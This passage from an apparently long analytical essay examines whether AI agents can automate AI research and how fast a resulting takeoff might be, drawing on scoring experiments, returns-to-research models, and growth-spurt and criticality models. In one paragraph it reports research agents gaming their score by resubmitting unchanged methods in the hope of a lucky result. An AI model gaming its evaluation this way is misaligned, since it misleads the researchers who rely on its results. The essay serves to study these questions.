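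But these were moments when a person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models may be quite good at noticing a mistake, but they rarely improve on a good decision. The judge was also an AI, and choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing whether to abandon a whole approach, which is where Kirgis and colleagues' agents did worst.

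### Whether scoring explains the difference

Every successful refinement above had an automatic score, unlike the research that the authors rejected. The results therefore may not support Lambert's expectation that AI can refine things but can't find new designs. Perhaps AI can find new methods too, as long as a computer can check which attempts worked.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide some of the best evidence on this, because they fixed the scoring and let AI agents choose the method. They studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received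 the model's score on several benchmarks. It could read the other agents' results before trying again. The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behaviour, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The experiment may therefore show the value of frequent feedback more than the quality of the agents' ideas, which is what the scoring explanation predicts.

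Most of the agents' methods weren't new. For sycophancy, 98% used one approach that built on an earlier paper, and for power seeking, 95% used one existing family of training methods. Chen and colleagues then ran two agents that could submit a method only if a language model judged it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a broader test of behaviour, the power-seeking method did much better than the usual approach, and the sycophancy method did worse. These agents can find unusual methods that work, but they tend not to look for them unless required to.

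Anthropic describes a similar result from April 2026. Its agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, and they designed every experiment themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computation. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

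In these projects, agents with an automatic score could do more than adjust settings. If the score explains their success, agents without a dependable score should fail even at refinement. Kirgis and colleagues' agents spent much of their time refining drafts. One of them went through ten rounds of AI review and revision, and its paper never got past "weak reject". This fits the scoring explanation better than the idea that AI is simply good at refining things.

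It could also count against the explanation, since each AI review did end with a verdict. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the original authors later complained about, but the agents used this feedback badly, adding caveats and making smaller claims when they needed to abandon the approach and try another. Still, a dozen or so verdicts on a whole paper are much less helpful than 150 scores for separate attempts. Kirgis and colleagues also can't say how good the AI reviewers were, because they had no good paper to test them on. If AI reviewers could reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train agents to produce it, and the problem might not last long.

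Automatic scores can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky result. That is easy to catch, much like the EURISKO rule that got credit for other rules' discoveries. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues worry that even honest agents' research on hard-to-judge questions could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. More attempts wouldn't fix that, because nobody would know which ones to keep.

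### When a model improves a stronger one

One experiment by Chen and colleagues bears on Tomasik's claim that improving an equal is harder than improving something much less intelligent. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct the same ten kinds of bad behaviour in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by one general index (158 against 156). Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training for good behaviour, scored 72%.

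So a system doesn't need to be smarter than another to improve it, at least in some respects. But the improvement was in behaviour, not intelligence. Sonnet could create training data but couldn't propose new training methods, and people already knew what good behaviour looked like. The 65% score may also be too high, because Sonnet used the same test to choose its best attempt. Tomasik's objection is strongest where nobody has a better example to copy, and this experiment didn't test such a case.

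### The price of scoring a new design

If scoring is what matters, new model designs should be a promising target for AI, because they can already be scored automatically by training two designs with the same amount of computation and comparing their loss. But a comparison that uses little computation can give the wrong answer.

In Gundlach and colleagues' smaller runs, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, and they estimated that it was hundreds of times as efficient at 2023 scale. A new design whose advantage also grew with scale, but from a lower starting point, might look no better than the transformer in a five-minute run, or even worse, and Autoresearch would then discard it. Kaplan and colleagues made a similar mistake in 2020, when they got the balance between model size and data wrong partly because they drew their conclusions from models that were too small.

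Refinements have less of this problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the ones they tested save about the same share of computation in small models as in large ones, so a short experiment is a fair test. This may explain part of AI's success at refinement. A computer can score both, but a refinement's score is often accurate after five minutes, while a new design may need a far larger run. If so, the difference between them comes mostly from the amount of computation needed for testing, and it would shrink as computation became cheaper.

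But a developer doesn't always need the larger run. Gundlach and colleagues discovered the transformer's better scaling with eight GPUs in three days, by training each design at a range of small sizes and comparing the slopes. An AI could screen new designs this way and save the large runs for the few that looked best. The estimates would be rough, as the range from 485 to 35,860 shows. They would probably also underrate new designs, since researchers spent years learning how to train transformers well, and a new design would be competing on its first attempt.

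## How the answer changes takeoff speed

If AI eventually does all the work of AI research, including finding and testing new designs, how fast it improves will depend on how much work each improvement takes and how much work the AI can do. One way to estimate both is to start from how long people took to create the AI.

### An AI that inherits 80 years of work

In *Why AI may not foom*, Maxwell supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that by 2080 it has produced an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined. The AI's software is then the product of 80 years of the field's work, and the AI adds another year's worth each year. So it improves by 1/80, or 1.25%, in its first year. Maxwell says the AI would take about 58 years to double the quality of its software, though compound growth at that rate gives 80 × ln 2, or about 55.

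In this case, the premise about improvement is true in comparison B, but takeoff still lasts for decades. A 1% gain takes under ten months, while creating the whole system took 80 years.

The result depends heavily on how much effort the AI can supply. Maxwell assumed that an AI with more hardware could divide its research among more workers with no loss of efficiency. If its owners gave it enough hardware for 30 times the effort, its software would double in 1.8 years instead of 55. If 30 times as many workers achieved only 8 times as much because they got in one another's way, doubling would take about seven years.

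Maxwell also assumed that the community did the same amount of work every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that staff at frontier AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If research effort doubles every year, researchers did half of all the work so far in the past year, and all of it equals 1.4 years of work at the current pace. An AI that matched those researchers would then double its software in about one year, without extra hardware. The whole field has probably grown more slowly than these few companies, but even if effort grew by only 20% a year, doubling would take about four years. Because most of the work is recent, the decades it took to create AI are a poor guide to how long it would take to double its quality.

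### When progress speeds up

Maxwell's calculation also assumes that software quality doubles whenever the total amount of research doubles. That may be too generous if ideas get harder to find, or too pessimistic if they don't get much harder. Charles Jones, an economist, left this open in a 1995 model of innovation, which the philosopher Toby Ord applies to AI in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*:

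*dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)*

*A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is how productive each one is. The other two constants determine how progress changes over time:

- *λ* measures the returns to parallel effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 50% faster, because they duplicate and interfere with one another's work.
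- *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a team of fixed size makes the same percentage gain every year. If it is 0.5, the team's percentage gain halves each time efficiency quadruples.

When AI does the research on a fixed amount of computing power, *C*, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. So *L* = *C* × *A*, and the equation becomes

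*dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)*

Efficiency grows exponentially if the exponent 1 + λ − β equals 1. Its percentage growth rate falls over time if the exponent is lower than 1 and rises if it is higher. The exponent is above 1 only when λ is greater than β, meaning the extra AI researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

This is the earlier toy example with doublings in place of 10% gains. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the difficulty by *g* = 2^β and the research that AI can do by *h* = 2^λ, so the next doubling takes *g*/*h* times as long as the one before.

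If the next improvement is easy to make, *δ* is high and progress is fast from the start. But *δ* has no effect on whether progress then speeds up or slows down. That depends on λ and β, and the fact that improving a system took less work than creating it tells us almost nothing about either. The disagreements about whether improvement stays easy are mostly about β:

| Position | β | Growth once AI does the research |
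|---|---|---|
| Each percentage gain stays as easy as the last | 0 | Accelerates |
| Ideas get harder to find as slowly as in Thorstad's chip example | About a fifth of λ | Accelerates |
| Constant recalcitrance, or the proportionality thesis as Maxwell interprets it | Equal to λ | Steady exponential |
| Difficulty outruns the AI's growing ability, as Tomasik suspects | Above λ | Percentage growth slows |
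| Refinement runs out, as Lambert expects | Low at first, then very high | A burst, then a stall until somebody finds a new design |
| A new paradigm takes off suddenly | Very low once the design works | A sudden jump |

The second row is based on computer chips, where each doubling of transistor numbers required 14% more research effort, though the equation leaves out the factories that chip progress also needs. The equation doesn't fit the last two rows well because it treats β as a constant.

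### Estimates of the returns to research

Ord uses the letter *r* for the exponent. Other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. The exponent and the ratio cross 1 at the same point but usually differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. Maxwell's calculation amounts to assuming that *r* is exactly 1.

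In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the ratio *r* from past research. They judged that AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, *r* is above 1. They also looked at a study of algorithms in general. On problems with very large amounts of data, about a quarter of the types of algorithm had doubled in efficiency more than once a year on average. Nearly half had barely improved over several decades, so some kinds of software evidently do run out of improvements, at least for a long time.

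Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a more detailed estimate. It starts with image recognition, where the data are best, and then makes a series of adjustments:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition models | 1.4 |
| Add the gains in ability that better training brings | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolds | 4 |
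| Remove the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove the chance to find algorithms for ever larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains that researchers will have used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range is 0.4 to 3.6, and Forethought thinks there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

The median of 1.2 is sensitive to the adjustments behind it. In the second step, Forethought doubled the estimate as a compromise between a factor of 1.7, suggested by small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 and keeping the other adjustments in proportion gives a final estimate of about 1.0. The adjustment for fixed hardware may also be too small. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from using more computation on designs that benefit from it, and a loop with fixed computing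 power wouldn't get that gain. Cutting *r* by a little over half at that step, instead of by 44%, would put the median below 1.

Even with *r* at 1.2, progress would accelerate slowly. Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, but AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. Forethought therefore multiplies λ by 0.5, the share of software progress it attributes to researchers' thinking, which makes *r* 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(0.25 − 0.3) times as long as the one before, or about 3.4% less time. Software would have to double 20 times before the pace of progress doubled.

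### How much progress might fit into a year

Forethought still expects rapid progress, mainly because of the jump when AI first takes over the research. It imagines a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. At the median values, having 30 times as many researchers speeds progress up by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Progress is therefore about 15 times as fast, with 900 times as much thinking. Five AI researchers who answered a survey gave estimates from 2 to 20 for AI progress overall, which would be about twice as high for software alone. Forethought chose a median of 8 for software, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems may already have used up the easiest gains.

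From there it forecasts:

| AI progress at the recent rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The forecast assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. Since computing power stays fixed in the model, three years' worth of AI progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

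A company could pass the three-year mark without any further acceleration, as long as the initial speed-up didn't fade. If software progress stayed at 8 times its recent pace for a year, that year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of AI progress overall. Ten years of AI progress in one year would require software progress to average 20 times its recent pace. That takes either an unusually large initial jump or a high *r* that lasts, and the dispute over β matters most in the second case.

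The speed-up could fade if software has a limit. Forethought guesses that, at full automation, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times as efficient. It calls this a massive uncertainty, and some of the gains would be far larger than any researchers have seen. The model also leaves out Lambert's main concern, that the current paradigm could stop yielding progress soon after automation, so the forecast is weak evidence against him. It leaves out new paradigms too, and Forethought thinks one would probably be necessary for 30 years of progress in a single year.

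### Generation time

In Jones's equation, better software immediately produces more research, and if the exponent is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a fixed date. Ord objects that real improvement comes in steps, each of which takes some time, because an AI can't help with research until somebody has built it.

This makes infinite growth much harder. Because a finite number of trips, each with a finite gain, can't add up to infinity, the AI would have to complete infinitely many trips before the fixed date. The generation time would have to shrink toward zero fast enough for all the trips together to take a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described such a case in 1985. If AI researchers take two years to double the speed of their own computers, they can make the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on, so all the doublings fit into four years.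 But if successive trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year, and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however large each gain is.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. The practical question is how short the generation time can become, which depends on the part of the system being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds for a better scaffold to months for better pretraining and decades for a new kind of chip-making technology. An AI may redesign its scaffold very quickly, but he expects the gains to run out soon if the underlying model stays the same.

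Once the generation time reaches its floor, Ord thinks growth could plausibly settle into a fast exponential and later level off as the AI approaches some limit. To use invented numbers, if each generation is twice as capable as the one before, AI becomes twice as capable each year with a floor of one year, but 4,096 times as capable each year with a floor of one month. Ruling out an asymptote therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would be dangerous, because it would bring a decade's progress every year.

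### Training each generation from scratch

Training is the obvious candidate for a floor, since a large run to produce new weights takes about three months. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note from Davidson's organisation, Forethought, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration but wouldn't stop it.

The argument is that developers can use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the model more capable. Suppose software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers also have to halve the training time, which they can do with a sixth doubling by training an equally capable model with half the computation. Acceleration then takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20% longer. If one doubling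 were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, so retraining matters most in the most explosive scenarios. At the slower pace that an *r* of 1.2 implies, retraining would raise the number of doublings from 20 to 21.

The same note simulates a less favourable case, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long. Under one middling set of assumptions, software reaches the model's asymptote in 5 months without retraining, in 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and in 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely, unless developers have already shortened their training runs or can make large improvements without retraining, such as better scaffolds. Retraining would therefore delay progress more after a sudden switch to automated research than after a gradual one, because developers would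 have had less time to shorten their runs.

The main weakness of the argument is that training time can't keep halving forever, and the argument assumes that developers can spread a run over enough chips to finish it in half the time. Small experiments can also greatly underestimate a new design, as they did with the transformer, so a developer who shortens every run may choose the wrong design for the next generation. Retraining is probably a modest obstacle to refinements, which developers can test with little compute, but a larger one to new designs.

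### If AI speeds up refinement more than new design

The single equation for software progress treats all research as one activity. To see what happens if AI is much better at one part of it, suppose that each cycle of progress takes two years of refinement followed by one year of work on a new design. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| What AI speeds up | Refinement | New design | Whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
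|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1x |
| Refinement, 20-fold | 0.1 years | 1 year | 1.1 years | 2.7x |
| Refinement, without limit | 0 years | 1 year | 1 year | 3x |
| New design, 5-fold | 2 years | 0.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.4x |
| Refinement 20-fold and new design 5-fold | 0.1 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years | 10x |

A 20-fold speed-up in refinement makes the whole cycle less than three times as fast, and even instant refinement would make it only three times as fast. After the 20-fold speed-up, design takes up almost the whole cycle, so making design 5 times as fast too brings the overall speed-up to 10-fold. Without faster refinement, the same improvement in design would have little effect. If AI agents keep doing well on work that can be scored quickly and badly on research that can't, we should expect a result closer to the second row than the last.

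The example also shows why a takeoff could begin quickly and then stop accelerating much. In the second row, the cycle falls from 3 years to 1.1, which would look like a large acceleration. But if AI still can't help with new designs, the next cycle can't take less than a year, however good AI becomes at refinement.

Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and expect AI to cause them. In their version, two algorithms take computation, but AI can improve only one. Suppose each takes 50 units, and AI repeatedly halves the second. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and 56.25, but never below 50. The first halving saves a quarter of the total, while later ones save almost nothing. A spurt can also end because the part AI can improve is near its own limit. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of its maximum efficiency, AI can only double its speed.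 Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with making a model run faster, and less with choosing its architecture.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps somebody pick apples. The comparison separates how fast the robot picks from how high it can reach. A robot that is only faster empties the low branches sooner but doesn't get any of the higher apples, which in AI research probably include most new designs.

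### When new designs restart acceleration

Growth spurts can follow one another if somebody keeps finding new designs. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this with a ratio:

*R = χ × a / σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, and *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. *σ*, "frontier hardness", is how quickly further progress gets harder. This *R* is different from the returns to research and from recalcitrance. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next cycle if *R* is above 1, but its effect shrinks with each cycle if *R* is below 1.

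In the model, each paradigm has a limit. As AI approaches it, *σ* rises without bound and *R* falls towards zero, so even a strong feedback loop stops amplifying its own gains. A new architecture or training method can move the limit further away, which lowers *σ* and can raise *R* above 1 again. Refinement may therefore produce real acceleration, as the optimists expect, and that acceleration may still stop near each paradigm's limit until somebody finds a new design.

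Burtsev runs the model with different strengths of feedback. He places human-level AI halfway to the paradigm's limit and superintelligence 80% of the way there, and he sets the pace without feedback so that human-level AI arrives in 2050, 24 years from the start. The last column follows from his formula:

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence | *R* at human level |
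|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 | 3.7 |

In the third row, *R* has already fallen below 1 when AI reaches human level, but the remaining time is only about a sixth of what it would be without feedback. Earlier improvements still make all later research more productive, even though new ones no longer amplify themselves. So takeoff can be much faster than it would be without feedback, even if progress isn't accelerating when AI reaches human level.

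These scenarios illustrate different outcomes and are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths, which no one has measured, and the positions of human-level AI and superintelligence are also arbitrary. If superintelligence lay beyond the limit of the current paradigm, none of the scenarios would reach it without a new design, and the time needed to find one would determine the length of the takeoff.

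Generation time also limits how fast amplification can happen in this model. Extra researchers and computing power help only until the wait for the next system becomes the bottleneck. If *R* is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, its effect can at most double every six months.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

The estimates of *r* apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own. A high *r* therefore isn't enough for that while AI still adds little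 to research.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On their calibration, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Using reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is not yet enough, though they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. In a research note (METR, 2026), two of them describe the calibration as "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

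A loop below the threshold can still greatly speed up progress. Nine is 60% of 15, so a 1% gain from outside the loop, such as hiring more researchers, would lead to roughly another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. If the ratio stayed at 0.6, the gains would eventually total 2.5%, including the original 1%. AI progress would then be 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback, but it would slow down if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

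Rapid progress can therefore have causes other than a self-sustaining loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) proposes a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor that is more efficient at improving AI, one that needs less work for an improvement of similar size or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. These gains must continue from one system to the next. In the toy example, if each improvement takes 10% more work than the one before but the supply of work grows by 20%, progress speeds up. This speedup would fail Sunehag's test because it comes from successors doing more work rather than improving AI more efficiently.

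Sunehag thinks this kind of acceleration is already possible. GitHub, a site where programmers store code, reported over five times as many saved changes in September 2026 as a year earlier. People select some of that code to train new models, so existing AI can add to its successors' training data even if each improvement takes more computation. But this growth requires more and more chips and electricity, whereas true recursive gains could continue for a while on the same hardware.

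Several companies might also sustain a loop together that none could sustain alone. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers each have an *R* below 1, but their improvements spread easily among them. They take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, compared with 6.1 years in a scenario where developers keep most of their improvements to themselves. These numbers are also illustrative, but the mechanism supports Hanson's picture of a whole field speeding up together. Measuring one company's feedback could therefore underestimate how close the field is to self-sustaining acceleration.

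The loop may also accelerate something narrower than intelligence. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at optimising algorithms, which is all the loop requires, while improving slowly at work that is hard to score or has little training data. Ord similarly notes that even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI better than people at everything. If takeoff requires broad gains in ability, it could remain slow even after the software loop becomes self-sustaining.
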